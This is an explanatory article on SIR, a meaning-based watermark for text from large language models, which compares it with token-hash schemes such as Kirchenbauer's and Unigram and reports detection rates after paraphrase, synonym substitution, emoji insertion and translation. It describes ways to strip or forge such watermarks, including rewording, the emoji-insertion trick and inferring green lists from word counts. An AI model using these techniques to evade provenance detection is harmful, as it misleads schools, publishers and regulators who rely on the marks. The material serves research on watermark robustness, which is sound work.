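# SIR: a semantic invariant watermark for text from large language models

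## The problem: a watermark that survives editing is easier to work out

SIR, short for semantic invariant robust watermark, is a method for marking text as machine-written while it is being produced by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, too faint for a reader to notice, that a detector can find afterwards. Aiwei Liu, Leyi Pan, Xuming Hu, Shiao Meng and Lijie Wen introduced SIR in 2023 in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*, which was published at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference. Hu worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and the others at Tsinghua University. Meng is the fourth author, though some accounts name Shu'ang Li, who co-wrote a different 2023 paper by largely the same group. That paper, *An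 Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, describes a watermark that outsiders can check for without learning how to forge it.

Watermarks matter more now than when SIR appeared because, as Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) point out in *AutoMark*, regulators require them and large providers use them. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can reword the text and hope the pattern disappears, or study a lot of marked text, work out the rule behind the pattern and undo it precisely. *Attack robustness* is how often a detector still recognises marked text after edits that keep its meaning. *Security* is how hard it is to infer the rule from marked text (Liu and colleagues call this "security robustness"). Earlier designs largely improved one by weakening the other, because of how they choose which words to favour.

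### How the Kirchenbauer scheme marks a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step it takes the prompt and the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits l into probabilities,

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i),

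and the program then samples: it draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add a step between the logits and the softmax. At each position the program does the following:

1. It hashes the preceding token, turning it into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same token. A provider who wants to keep the rule private mixes a secret key into the hash.
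2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and samples as usual.

With δ = 2, a green token's weight in the softmax grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. If green tokens together had half the probability before the bias, they have 88% after it. The bias has little effect when one token is already very likely. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" and happens to be red, its chance falls to 93% at worst. The watermark therefore builds up where several words could plausibly come next. It is weak in passages that allow only one continuation, such as memorised text or much computer code.

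Detection does not need the language model. Anyone with the hash function and the key can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many tokens fall on it. Text written without knowledge of the lists should land on green about γ of the time. For T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the excess of green tokens over the expected number, in standard deviations. Take 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Chance predicts 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so a text with 130 gives z ≈ 4.2. Under the assumptions of the test, unmarked text exceeds z = 4 about three times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated some 500 texts of about 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and found on average 159.5 green tokens in each. At the threshold of z = 4 they detected 98.4% of the texts. Most of the misses were passages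 that had left the model little choice.

### The number of preceding tokens

That experiment hashed one preceding token, but the number is adjustable, and researchers count it in two incompatible ways. Liu and colleagues write KGW-k for the Kirchenbauer scheme and describe k as the number of preceding tokens that enter the hash, so KGW-1 would use one. In their experiments, however, KGW-1 uses a single global list at every position and ignores the preceding text. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed this fixed-list version under the name Unigram in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. They also number it 1, because they count the current token along with the ones before it. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) call it k = 0 in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, as does the SIR paper's own review of earlier work. The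 SIR experiments are consistent with KGW-1 being Unigram, KGW-2 hashing one preceding token, and KGW-4 hashing three.

The number of tokens in the hash matters because a detector can rebuild the list at a position only if the same tokens still precede it. Changing one token changes the lists at every later position whose hash included it, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues call attack amplification. With five tokens in the hash, one changed token re-randomises the lists at the next five positions.

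For example, suppose a text has 200 tokens, 160 of them green, which is close to the average in the OPT experiment and gives a z of 8.5. An editor who does not know the lists then replaces every fifth token. Each replacement is green only by chance, and so is each later token whose list changes as a result. The table gives the expected z after these 40 edits and the number of separate lists an eavesdropper would have to learn for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

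| Scheme | Preceding tokens in the hash | Positions one edit disturbs | Expected z after 40 edits | Separate green lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW-1 (Unigram) | 0 | 1 | 6.8 | 1 |
| KGW-2 | 1 | 2 | 5.1 | 50,000 |
| KGW-3 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.5 billion |
| KGW-4 | 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 125 trillion |

The same edits that leave Unigram far above the threshold of 4 push KGW-4 down to a level that ordinary text often reaches.

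Measurements agree with the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite marked passages and set the detector so that it flagged 1% of unmarked text. On continuations of Wikipedia passages, it caught 87% of the rewritten texts with a Unigram mark and 57% of those with the original Kirchenbauer mark. When a paraphrasing model called DIPPER did the rewriting, the gap widened, to 73% against 39%. On answers to questions from Reddit, ChatGPT's rewrites reduced detection of both marks further and the gap was smaller, 44% against 33%. Zhao and colleagues also prove that Unigram's fixed list is twice as robust to edits as the original scheme. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer kind of watermark that carries a short message. As the hash grows from two tokens to four, scattered substitutions, insertions and deletions do much more harm.

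A fixed list also withstands an attack that needs no rewriting. A user asks the model to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. In a watermark that hashes preceding words, the deletion changes every hash that included an emoji, which removes the watermark. Unigram has no such hash, so the remaining words keep their colours.

### What a simple rule gives away

The last column of the table shows the drawback. With a single list, the model overuses the same words in every text it writes. Without access to the detector, an observer can collect a large sample of its output, compare the word frequencies with those of ordinary text, and treat the words that appear too often as green.

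Including one preceding token in the hash makes this harder but still possible. The observer now has to look at what follows each particular word, and common words provide plenty of data. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) concede that a third party could learn these lists by looking for next words that are rarer than expected, and they recommend a more secure variant when the rule must stay secret. With several tokens in the hash, the observer has too little data, because most combinations of three or four tokens rarely recur.

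Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and favour robustness. They think an attacker without access to the original, unmarked model would find it surprisingly difficult to turn a guessed list into a useful attack, and that a provider could replace the list from time to time. Later work, cited in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), weakens the first argument by describing an attacker who reconstructs Unigram's split almost exactly. Replacing the list limits how long a stolen one stays useful, but the detector must then try every list that was ever used.

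Liu and colleagues make the more basic point that robustness to attacks means little once the rule is known. The figures for rewritten text all apply only to an editor who doesn't know which words are green. Someone who has the list can replace green words with red synonyms wherever they fit, and so remove the watermark with far fewer changes. They can also forge the watermark by writing a text with many green words, which the detector will attribute to the provider's model.

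Unigram can also mistake human text for watermarked text. The z-test assumes a random split of the vocabulary, and a scheme that draws a new split for each context comes close to that, but Unigram uses the same split throughout. If that split happens to put many common words on the green list, human text will look watermarked, and testing more text will not average the error away. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* checked 10,000 unmarked samples across 100 keys and found false-positive rates far from the intended 1%. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter threshold, z = 6, and their guarantee against false alarms covers only text with a sufficiently varied vocabulary.

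### Ways out

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recognised this trade-off in their first paper. For the plain scheme, they suggest using two or three preceding tokens as a compromise. They also describe a variant in which a token's colour depends on the token itself and one of the last h tokens, chosen by a pseudo-random rule. Changing a token then disturbs each of the next h positions with probability 1/h, so on average it disturbs one position besides its own, whatever the value of h. An eavesdropper also cannot easily tell which tokens entered the hash. This variant reduces the trade-off considerably and is a stronger baseline than the plain KGW-k schemes that Liu and colleagues compared with SIR.

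The watermark still relies on exact tokens. A thorough paraphrase leaves few of them next to the same tokens as before, so the detector has only the surviving fragments to work with. Detection is much easier in longer texts. When volunteers rewrote marked passages to remove the mark, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Many texts that people would like to check, such as product reviews and social media posts, are much shorter.

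SynthID-Text, which Google has deployed in its Gemini models, also relies on tokens rather than meaning. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) seed it with a hash of the last four tokens and a secret key, as they describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announces a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models and acknowledges that a rewrite that replaces every word will remove the watermark.

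SIR makes the green list depend on the meaning of the text so far, which a paraphrase preserves, instead of on its exact tokens. Since meaning varies widely from one text to the next, the lists vary too, so counting words across a large amount of output should reveal little about them.

SIR needs a function that gives nearly the same list for two texts with the same meaning and unrelated lists for texts with unrelated meanings. An ordinary hash is unsuitable because its output changes completely with the smallest change in its input, so Liu and colleagues train a small neural network to approximate the function.

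## How SIR turns meaning into a watermark

SIR adds two models to the language model that writes the text. The first, an embedding model, converts a text into a vector called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The second, a small network that Liu and colleagues trained and call the watermark model (T), converts the embedding into watermark logits, one small number for each token in the vocabulary. These logits serve the same purpose as the green and red lists in the Kirchenbauer scheme.

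### One generation step

To produce the next token, the program does the following:

1. It gives the prompt and the text so far to the language model, which returns a logit for every token.
2. It gives the text generated so far, without the prompt, to the embedding model, which returns an embedding e.
3. It passes e through the watermark model, which returns a value very close to +1 or −1 for almost every token.
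4. It multiplies these values by a strength δ and adds them to the language model's logits.
5. It picks a token from the result, by sampling or by any other method.

Tokens with +1 are green and tokens with −1 are red. The same word can be green in a news story about a missile alert and red in a recipe. The program leaves out the prompt because a detector must repeat steps 2 and 3, usually with only the finished text.

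SIR raises the logits of green tokens by δ and lowers those of red tokens by δ, so the gap between the colours is 2δ. The Kirchenbauer scheme only raises the green ones, so its gap is δ. Because only differences between logits affect the softmax, SIR with δ = 1 biases the text as much as the Kirchenbauer scheme with δ = 2. The example command in THU-BPM's *A Semantic Invariant Robust (SIR) Watermark for Large Language Models*, the code that the Tsinghua group published with the paper, uses δ = 1.

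### Why the choice of embedding model matters

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Text embeddings mostly have similarities between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues compared three embedding models. BERT is an older language model trained to fill in missing words. Sentence-BERT and Compositional-BERT are versions of it trained further to judge how similar sentences are. Plain BERT is unsuitable because it gives almost every pair of texts a high similarity score. Suppose unrelated texts score 0.95 on average and a good paraphrase scores 0.98. The watermark model would have to produce unrelated lists at 0.95 and nearly identical ones at 0.98, so a harmless rewording could change the list as much as a new subject would.

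The similarity scores from the two specialised models, Compositional-BERT and Sentence-BERT, form a roughly bell-shaped curve around a moderate average, which makes it possible to tell a paraphrase from an unrelated text. Liu and colleagues chose Compositional-BERT, whose average similarity was 0.45 in their data, and expect Sentence-BERT to work about as well.

### What the watermark model has to learn

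The watermark model is tiny compared with a language model. Its first layer takes the embedding, two middle layers each add their result to their own input (a residual connection), and a final layer produces the output. Training uses only embeddings, so it doesn't involve the language model. For the paper, Liu and colleagues trained the watermark model on embeddings of text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested the watermark on web text from another dataset. The example in their code instead trains on 2,000 texts from a sentence-similarity dataset.

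They set three requirements for the watermark logits:

- **Similar meanings get similar logits.** The similarity between two sets of watermark logits should follow the similarity between the two texts, but cover the full range from −1 to 1. A wide range gives the watermark more variety and so makes its rule harder to infer.
- **No token has an advantage overall.** Across many texts, each token's watermark logits should add up to zero. Otherwise an observer could find green words by counting, as with Unigram's fixed list.
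- **Green and red balance within each text.** At any position, half the vocabulary should be green and half red, which keeps the detector's score stable.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the network falls short of these requirements. The loss has two parts.

### The similarity loss

The similarity loss covers the relation between meanings and logits. For every pair of training texts i and j, it compares the similarity of their watermark logits with a target:

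L_s = Σ_i Σ_j | cos(T(e_i), T(e_j)) − tanh(k₁ · (cos(e_i, e_j) − m)) |

Here cos is cosine similarity, and m is its average over all pairs of embeddings. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between −1 and 1, and k₁ = 20 sets its steepness. Subtracting m gives a pair of average similarity a target of 0. Multiplying by 20 then spreads small differences from the average across almost the whole range.

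The table below lists the targets for m = 0.45. The last column gives the share of tokens that would have the same colour in both texts if the network met the target exactly and all its values had the same magnitude.

| Similarity of the embeddings | 20 × (similarity − 0.45) | Target for the watermark logits | Tokens with the same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −3 | −0.995 | under 1% |
| 0.40 | −1 | −0.76 | 12% |
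| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1.00 | 100% |

The target changes from opposite lists to identical ones almost entirely between similarities of 0.3 and 0.6, so a close paraphrase at 0.9 and a loosely related text at 0.6 have practically the same target. This leaves a wide margin for rewording, but texts on related subjects also share much of their lists, so the watermark varies less than the range of possible meanings might suggest.

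The network cannot meet all the targets at once. If two texts each have a target similarity of −0.76 with a third, meeting both targets requires the two texts' watermark logits to have a similarity of at least 0.16 with each other, whatever the texts are about. But when Liu and colleagues plotted the similarity of embeddings against the similarity of watermark logits, they found that very similar embeddings reliably gave very similar watermark logits, which is the case that matters for paraphrases.

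### The normalization loss

The normalization loss covers the other two requirements. With i running over texts and j over the network's outputs, it is

L_n = Σ_i | Σ_j T(e_i)^(j) | + Σ_j | Σ_i T(e_i)^(j) | + λ₁ Σ_i Σ_j | R − |T(e_i)^(j)| |

- Σ_j T(e_i)^(j) adds up all the outputs for one text. Pushing it towards zero balances green and red within that text.
- Σ_i T(e_i)^(j) adds up one output over all texts. Pushing it towards zero keeps the tokens that depend on this output from being green more often than red.
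- | R − |T(e_i)^(j)| | is the gap between the size of a single output and a constant R. Pushing it towards zero gives all outputs about the same size, whatever their sign.

Liu and colleagues print the last term without the inner absolute value. As printed, the term would pull every output to +R and work against the rest of the loss, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the outputs' absolute values.

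The equal-size term matters because a sum of zero does not guarantee equal numbers of green and red. One output of +9 and nine outputs of −1 add up to zero, yet nine of the ten are red. If all outputs have the same size, a zero sum means an even split. The term also keeps outputs away from zero, where a slight change in the embedding could flip a token's colour.

The total loss is L = L_s + λ₂L_n, with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.1, so the equal-size term has a weight of 1 in the total and the two balancing terms each have a weight of 0.1.

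### From network outputs to coloured tokens

After training, the outputs still vary in size. A last step replaces each output x with tanh(1000x), which is so steep that an output of 0.003 becomes 0.995. Only outputs within a few thousandths of zero end up clearly between −1 and +1.

Liu and colleagues compared this with three gentler curves, including one that spread the values evenly between −1 and 1. At the same δ, all four had almost the same effect on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a reference language model predicts a text. The gentler curves needed a larger δ to detect the watermark equally well, because they gave many tokens a value near zero, which adds little to the detector's score. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the damage to a text depends mainly on the largest boost any token receives, so it makes sense to give every green token that same boost.

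The network also has far fewer outputs than a language model has tokens. Vocabulary sizes vary between language models, so Liu and colleagues fixed the number of outputs at 1,000 and randomly assigned each token to one of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about 50 tokens share each output and always have the same colour as each other. One trained network can then work with many language models, each with its own mapping file.

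The mapping is random, so it does not depend on what the tokens mean. "Big" and "large" will probably depend on different outputs, so replacing one with the other can turn a green token red even if the list has not changed. Schäfer and colleagues observe that SIR's signal depends mainly on the meaning of the context, whereas the signal of X-SIR, a multilingual variant, also depends on the meaning of the candidate word.

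To save time, Liu and colleagues recompute the watermark logits every 5 to 10 tokens instead of at every token, since one more word rarely changes the meaning of a passage much. A text of 200 tokens then needs 20 to 40 runs of the embedding model instead of 200. The embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens, so the program truncates longer contexts. This did not harm detection in tests with texts of 600 tokens.

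### Detection

The detector goes through a text and recomputes the watermark logits from the words before each position. It needs the tokenizer, the embedding model, the watermark model and the mapping, but not the language model. It looks up the value of the token that actually appears at each position and averages these values over the N tokens of the text:

score = (1/N) Σ_j P_W^(t_j)

Here P_W^(t_j) is the watermark logit of the token at position j, before multiplication by δ. A text with equal numbers of green and red tokens scores 0, and a text with only green tokens scores 1. In THU-BPM's sample output, a natural text scores −0.12 and a watermarked one scores 0.61.

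Liu and colleagues call this average a z-score, which is misleading next to the z of the Kirchenbauer test. Values of 0.4 or 0.6 would be negligible as ordinary z-scores, but here they are strong evidence. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Adding 1 to each value and halving it turns +1 into 1 and −1 into 0, so the sum of the converted values is G, the number of green tokens. Putting G into the Kirchenbauer formula with γ = 0.5 gives

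z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4) = score × √N.

In one example from the paper, LLaMA-7B wrote a news story about a false missile alert in Hawaii with the SIR watermark. The story scored 0.77, and 0.41 after GPT-3.5 rewrote it. Over 200 tokens, an average of 0.41 means 141 green tokens and 59 red ones, so z = 41/7.07 ≈ 5.8, well above the Kirchenbauer threshold of 4.

The conversion assumes that half the vocabulary is green. *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (2023), which tested SIR on OPT, LLaMA and Mistral models, confirms that the green share stays very close to 0.5 at every step. A provider who wants a different share can retrain the network with a modified loss. For a green share of a quarter, the loss counts each positive output three times, so one green token balances three red ones.

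### Why the usual false-alarm rate does not apply

As with Unigram, splitting the vocabulary evenly does not guarantee that half the tokens in a human text will be green. SIR relies on training to balance each token's colour over many texts. Liu and colleagues say they can't guarantee an average of zero on unmarked text, especially text unlike the training data. For example, a network trained on encyclopedia articles might colour the most common words in chat messages or legal contracts green more often than red.

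Even if the average is exactly zero, scores can vary more than the z-test assumes. The test treats the N tokens as independent coin tosses, but in SIR all the tokens between two updates share one list, and the next list is usually similar because the meaning has hardly changed. If "the" is green at the start of a paragraph, it will probably stay green to the end, and every occurrence will raise the score. Within a single text, SIR therefore behaves much like Unigram.

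A rough calculation shows how much repeated tokens can raise the false-positive rate. Take an unmarked text of 200 tokens in which seven common tokens occur 12, 10, 8, 6, 6, 5 and 4 times and 149 others occur once each. If every occurrence had its own random colour, the sum of the 200 values would have a variance of 200. If the list never changed within the text, the variance would be the sum of the squared counts, 570, and the standard deviation would be 1.7 times as large. A z of 4 would then be only about 2.4 true standard deviations above the average, and unmarked texts would exceed it about nine times in 1,000 instead of three times in 100,000. This is the extreme case, since SIR's lists do change as a text develops, but the true rate could still be well above three in 100,000.

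A safer method is to score a large sample of unmarked texts and set the threshold so that the detector flags the desired share of them, such as 1%. Liu and colleagues did this in their experiments, as did Schäfer and colleagues. The resulting false-alarm rate holds only for texts similar to the sample, so a threshold based on news articles may flag a different share of unmarked student essays.

### MarkLLM

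The group now recommends running SIR through MarkLLM, its open-source toolkit for text watermarks, rather than the original code. *MarkLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with nine algorithms. Seven change the logits: the Kirchenbauer scheme, Unigram, SIR, X-SIR, the group's publicly verifiable watermark (UPV), and two methods for text where the model has little choice of next token, SWEET and EWD. The other two, EXP and EXP-Edit, instead steer the random draw of each token.

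All nine algorithms use the same commands. A user loads an algorithm by name and supplies a configuration file, and can then generate text with or without the watermark, run the detector, or request data for a visualization. For SIR, the visualization highlights the green and red tokens in the text. The toolkit also includes 12 tools for testing detection, resistance to editing, and text quality, so researchers can compare SIR with other algorithms under the same conditions.

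By September 2025, the *MarkLLM* repository's update log listed eleven more methods, bringing the total to twenty. Among them are Google's SynthID-Text and two versions of SemStamp, which works with the meaning of whole sentences. Contributors also added an attack that tries to steal a watermark's rule from marked text.

The SIR configuration in MarkLLM differs from the paper's in one important setting, the number of network outputs. Schäfer and colleagues, who kept the toolkit's settings for their tests, report δ = 1, a new list every 10 tokens and the large version of Compositional-BERT, but 300 outputs instead of 1,000. Their Llama model has 128,256 tokens, so about 430 tokens share each output. Results from MarkLLM therefore apply to a coarser watermark than the paper's.

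Anyone can download the toolkit's default watermark models. SIR as Liu and colleagues describe it has no separate secret key, so its secrecy depends on the trained network and the mapping. Someone with copies of both can work out the colour of every token in a text. A provider who wants to keep the colouring rule private would have to train a new network and draw a new random mapping.

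## How well the mark survives paraphrase, word substitution and translation

An edit can weaken the SIR watermark by replacing green tokens with tokens that may be red, and by altering the text that determines the colours of later tokens. Liu and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for the most an edit can change the detector's score.

### The robustness bound

Let U be the set of tokens that an editor changes in a text of N tokens. Write P_j for the watermark logit of the token at position j, and e_j and e′_j for the embeddings of the text before that position, without and with the edit. The bound is

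|Δscore| ≤ (1/N) · ( Σ_{j in U} |P_j| + Σ_{j not in U} L · |e_j − e′_j| )

The first sum is roughly the number of changed tokens, because nearly every |P_j| is close to 1. Changing 40 of 200 tokens therefore adds about 0.2 to the limit. The second sum covers the unchanged tokens. L is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the watermark logits can change as the embedding changes. If a paraphrase barely changes the embeddings, the second sum should stay small. Liu and colleagues conclude that the watermark is theoretically robust to edits that preserve the meaning.

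A rough calculation, not from the paper, suggests that the bound guarantees very little. The last step of the watermark model, tanh(1000x), has a slope of 1,000 at zero, so it can multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by 1,000. If that constant is 1, then L = 1,000. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 0.14 apart, so the bound on the change in a watermark logit is 140, although no logit can change by more than 2. Even if the network were a hundred times less sensitive, the bound would be 1.4, which is more than enough to erase a typical score of 0.6.

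A different weakness of the first sum is its assumption that a changed token's new value is zero. This is reasonable as an average, but a single replacement can turn +1 into −1, so the formula describes a typical edit rather than the worst one.

In practice SIR can do much better than the bound, because training pushes the network's outputs away from zero, where tanh(1000x) is steepest. At an output of 0.01, the slope is already below 0.00001. How often a paraphrase still flips a token's colour depends on the trained network and the embedding model, so it has to be measured experimentally.

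### Paraphrase

Liu and colleagues tested the watermark in 2023 on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model the first 30 tokens of web texts from the C4 dataset, had it write the next 200, and used the original continuations as human text. They then paraphrased the marked texts with GPT-3.5 and with DIPPER, which they ran at two settings, one that changes many of the words and another that also reorders the content.

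The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR, which is the share of marked texts the detector catches when it is set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The tests covered sampling and beam search, which follows several candidate continuations and picks the most probable.

| Rewriter | Decoding | SIR | KGW-1 | KGW-2 | KGW-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Sampling | 0.740 | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.225 |
| DIPPER, words | Sampling | 0.765 | 0.715 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
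| DIPPER, words and order | Sampling | 0.875 | 0.765 | 0.470 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Beam search | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.655 | 0.420 |
| DIPPER, words | Beam search | 0.890 | 0.930 | 0.770 | 0.380 |
| DIPPER, words and order | Beam search | 0.870 | 0.910 | 0.725 | 0.315 |

SIR clearly outperformed the schemes that hash preceding tokens. The gap between SIR and KGW-1, which uses a fixed list, was smaller, with SIR ahead under sampling and KGW-1 ahead under beam search. The rates are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests about 200 texts per test. If so, the 1% threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring human texts, and a difference as small as 0.765 versus 0.715 could easily be due to chance.

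Liu and colleagues regard KGW-1 as the upper limit of robustness for watermarks that change the logits, because an edit to its text affects only the edited token. SIR could still beat it because detection also depends on how unmarked texts score. When the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, KGW-1 caught only 96% of unedited watermarked texts, while SIR caught them all. When it allowed 10%, KGW-1 moved slightly ahead of SIR with all three rewriters, even with sampling. A few human texts probably happened to use many words from KGW-1's fixed list, which raised the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%.

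The paper's headline figure for SIR after rewriting is an F1 of 0.93. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of marked texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are marked. The figure is averaged over the three rewriters and two decoding methods, using the threshold that gives the best F1 in each case. KGW-1 reaches 0.94 by the same calculation. A detector can have a high F1 and still raise many false alarms. With equal numbers of marked and human texts, a detector that catches 95% of the marked texts and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones also has an F1 of 0.93. The TPR at 1% FPR is more informative for a school or publisher that wants to avoid false accusations.

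Pan and colleagues used MarkLLM to repeat the comparison on 200 marked texts from a LLaMA model. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the best F1 was 0.923 for SIR, 0.932 for Unigram and 0.803 for the Kirchenbauer scheme. After DIPPER rewrote them, the scores were 0.902, 0.908 and 0.785, respectively. These results support the original finding that SIR is about as robust as Unigram's fixed list, but the test was not independent because four members of the team also wrote the SIR paper.

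Schäfer and colleagues reported an independent test in June 2026. They generated text with Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite it. They ran the test three times, with 500 marked texts each time, and set the detection thresholds on unmarked text from the same model. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught 63.1% of the rewritten SIR texts and 19.9% of those with a Kirchenbauer mark that hashed three preceding tokens. At a nominal 5%, they caught 83.8% and 39.4%. The 19.9% is close to the 22.5% that Liu and colleagues had measured for KGW-4, which also appears to hash three tokens.

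After paraphrase, only ATW, which also uses the meaning of the preceding text, did better than SIR at a 1% false positive rate, reaching 64.6%. When Schäfer and colleagues set the threshold on human-written text instead, SIR came first with 73.3%. They did not test a watermark with a fixed list, such as Unigram, so their results do not change the comparison between SIR and Unigram.

Reordering could be a particular problem for SIR, because each token's colour depends on the text before it. If a paraphraser moves the last sentence to the front, the detector computes its colours from a different context. Schäfer and colleagues found only a moderate loss when they raised DIPPER's reordering setting from 0 to 100, with SIR's TPR at 1% FPR falling from 0.874 to 0.774. Ai and He (2026), who introduce a competing watermark in *PASA*, report a much lower rate of 0.290 after DIPPER had rewritten and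 heavily reordered the text. In their test with another paraphraser, the language model OPT-2.7B, the rate was 0.595. The size of the loss remains uncertain because the two studies used different language models.

Like other watermarks, the SIR watermark is easier to detect after rewriting when the text is longer. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.784 for SIR on texts of 50 tokens, 0.875 for 100 tokens and 0.987 for 600. KGW-1's F1 was within 0.011 of SIR's at every length.

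### Word substitution and other edits

Replacing single words is a different test of SIR because most of the text stays the same. When Liu and colleagues replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, without considering the context, SIR was about as robust as KGW-2. Many synonyms fit only some contexts. For example, "fire" can replace "dismiss" in a story about a lost job, but not in one about a judge who dismisses a claim. In a second test, they used BERT to choose replacements that changed the embedding as little as possible, and SIR was then nearly as robust as KGW-1.

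The context check protects the words around a replacement, but not the replacement itself, since a synonym's colour is usually unrelated to the original word's. A simple model, again not from the paper, separates the two effects. Let s be the score before editing, r the share of tokens replaced, and c the share of the remaining tokens that keep their colour. If replacements are green or red with equal probability, and colour changes affect green and red tokens alike, the expected score is

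s · (1 − r) · (2c − 1).

The factor 2c − 1 arises because each token that changes colour counts against the mark instead of for it. Replacing half the tokens in a 200-token text with s = 0.6 lowers the score to 0.3 and z to 4.2 if the remaining tokens all keep their colours. If a tenth of the remaining tokens change colour, the score falls to 0.24 and z to 3.4. With a perfect embedding model, c would equal 1, and SIR would lose as much as a fixed list does.

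In the MarkLLM rerun, SIR's F1 after plain synonym substitution was 0.940, compared with 0.990 for Unigram and 0.915 for the Kirchenbauer scheme. With the context check, SIR's score rose only to 0.948, while the Kirchenbauer scheme's rose to 0.958. This is surprising if the check helps mainly by preserving meaning, because the Kirchenbauer scheme does not use meaning.

Schäfer and colleagues tested heavier edits, using BERT to replace up to half of the words with the most probable word for each gap, which need not be a synonym. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector still identified 87.8% of the SIR texts after these replacements, and 90.4% after half of the words were deleted at random. These figures come from a single run with 500 texts per test, but they suggest that scattered edits reduce detection less than a full paraphrase does.

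SIR also survived the emoji-insertion attack, which Liu and colleagues ran with asterisks instead of emojis. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector still caught 96.9% of SIR texts and 97.3% of KGW-1 texts, but under 1% of KGW-2 texts. SIR's lists survived because the embeddings stayed similar enough despite the asterisks.

Pasting a marked passage into a longer human text dilutes the mark. For example, 150 tokens with a score of 0.6 among 600 unmarked ones give an average of 0.12. The detector may also compute the colours from human text that was not there when the model wrote the passage. With 150 marked and 600 human tokens on the same topic, SIR's F1 was 0.918, nearly the same as KGW-1's 0.920. When the topics differed, SIR's F1 fell to 0.881, while KGW-1's was 0.918. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable because they expect most pasted text to be on the same topic as the text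 around it.

### Translation

Translation keeps the meaning but replaces nearly every token. SIR's context may therefore survive, at least if the embedding model places a German text near its English original, but the translated words, like synonyms, usually have colours unrelated to those of the words they replace. Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate their marked English texts into German and French. SIR's true positive rate at a nominal 1% false positive rate fell to 0.211 for German and 0.180 for French.

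X-SIR, the multilingual variant, addresses the second problem by grouping tokens with similar meanings and giving all tokens in a group the same watermark logit. Zhiwei He and colleagues, including Aiwei Liu, introduced it in 2024 in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*. If "house" and the German "Haus" are in the same group, translating one into the other preserves the colour, provided that the meaning of the context also survives. Schäfer and colleagues tested X-SIR with a multilingual embedding model and found that it did better than SIR after translation but slightly worse on unedited and paraphrased text.

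Schäfer and colleagues went further with their own watermark, Dual-Embedding Watermarking (DEW). It uses the meaning of both the context and each candidate token, and it has no fixed groups or trained watermark model. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes an embedding of the preceding tokens with a multilingual model. In the main tests, it uses only the last three tokens.
2. It takes the 32 most likely next tokens and looks up their embeddings in the language model's own table.
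3. It multiplies both kinds of embedding by random matrices generated from a secret key. This gives vectors with the same number of dimensions, n, which the program scales to length 1.
4. It calculates the dot product of the context vector p_C with each token vector p_T, and adds the bias λ · tanh(γ√n · p_T·p_C) to that token's logit.

The dot product of random vectors of length 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so multiplying by √n gives it a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.5, the curve is much gentler than SIR's tanh(1000x), so a small change in the context or the token shifts the bias slightly instead of flipping a colour. The detector adds up the biases of the tokens that appear in the text.

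The next table gives the TPR at a nominal 1% FPR from the same tests. The strength λ sets the largest possible bias.

| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 0.974 | 0.631 | 0.211 | 0.180 |
| X-SIR | 0.919 | 0.586 | 0.293 | 0.213 |
| DEW, λ = 2.0 | 0.986 | 0.352 | 0.438 | 0.243 |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | 0.999 | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.299 |
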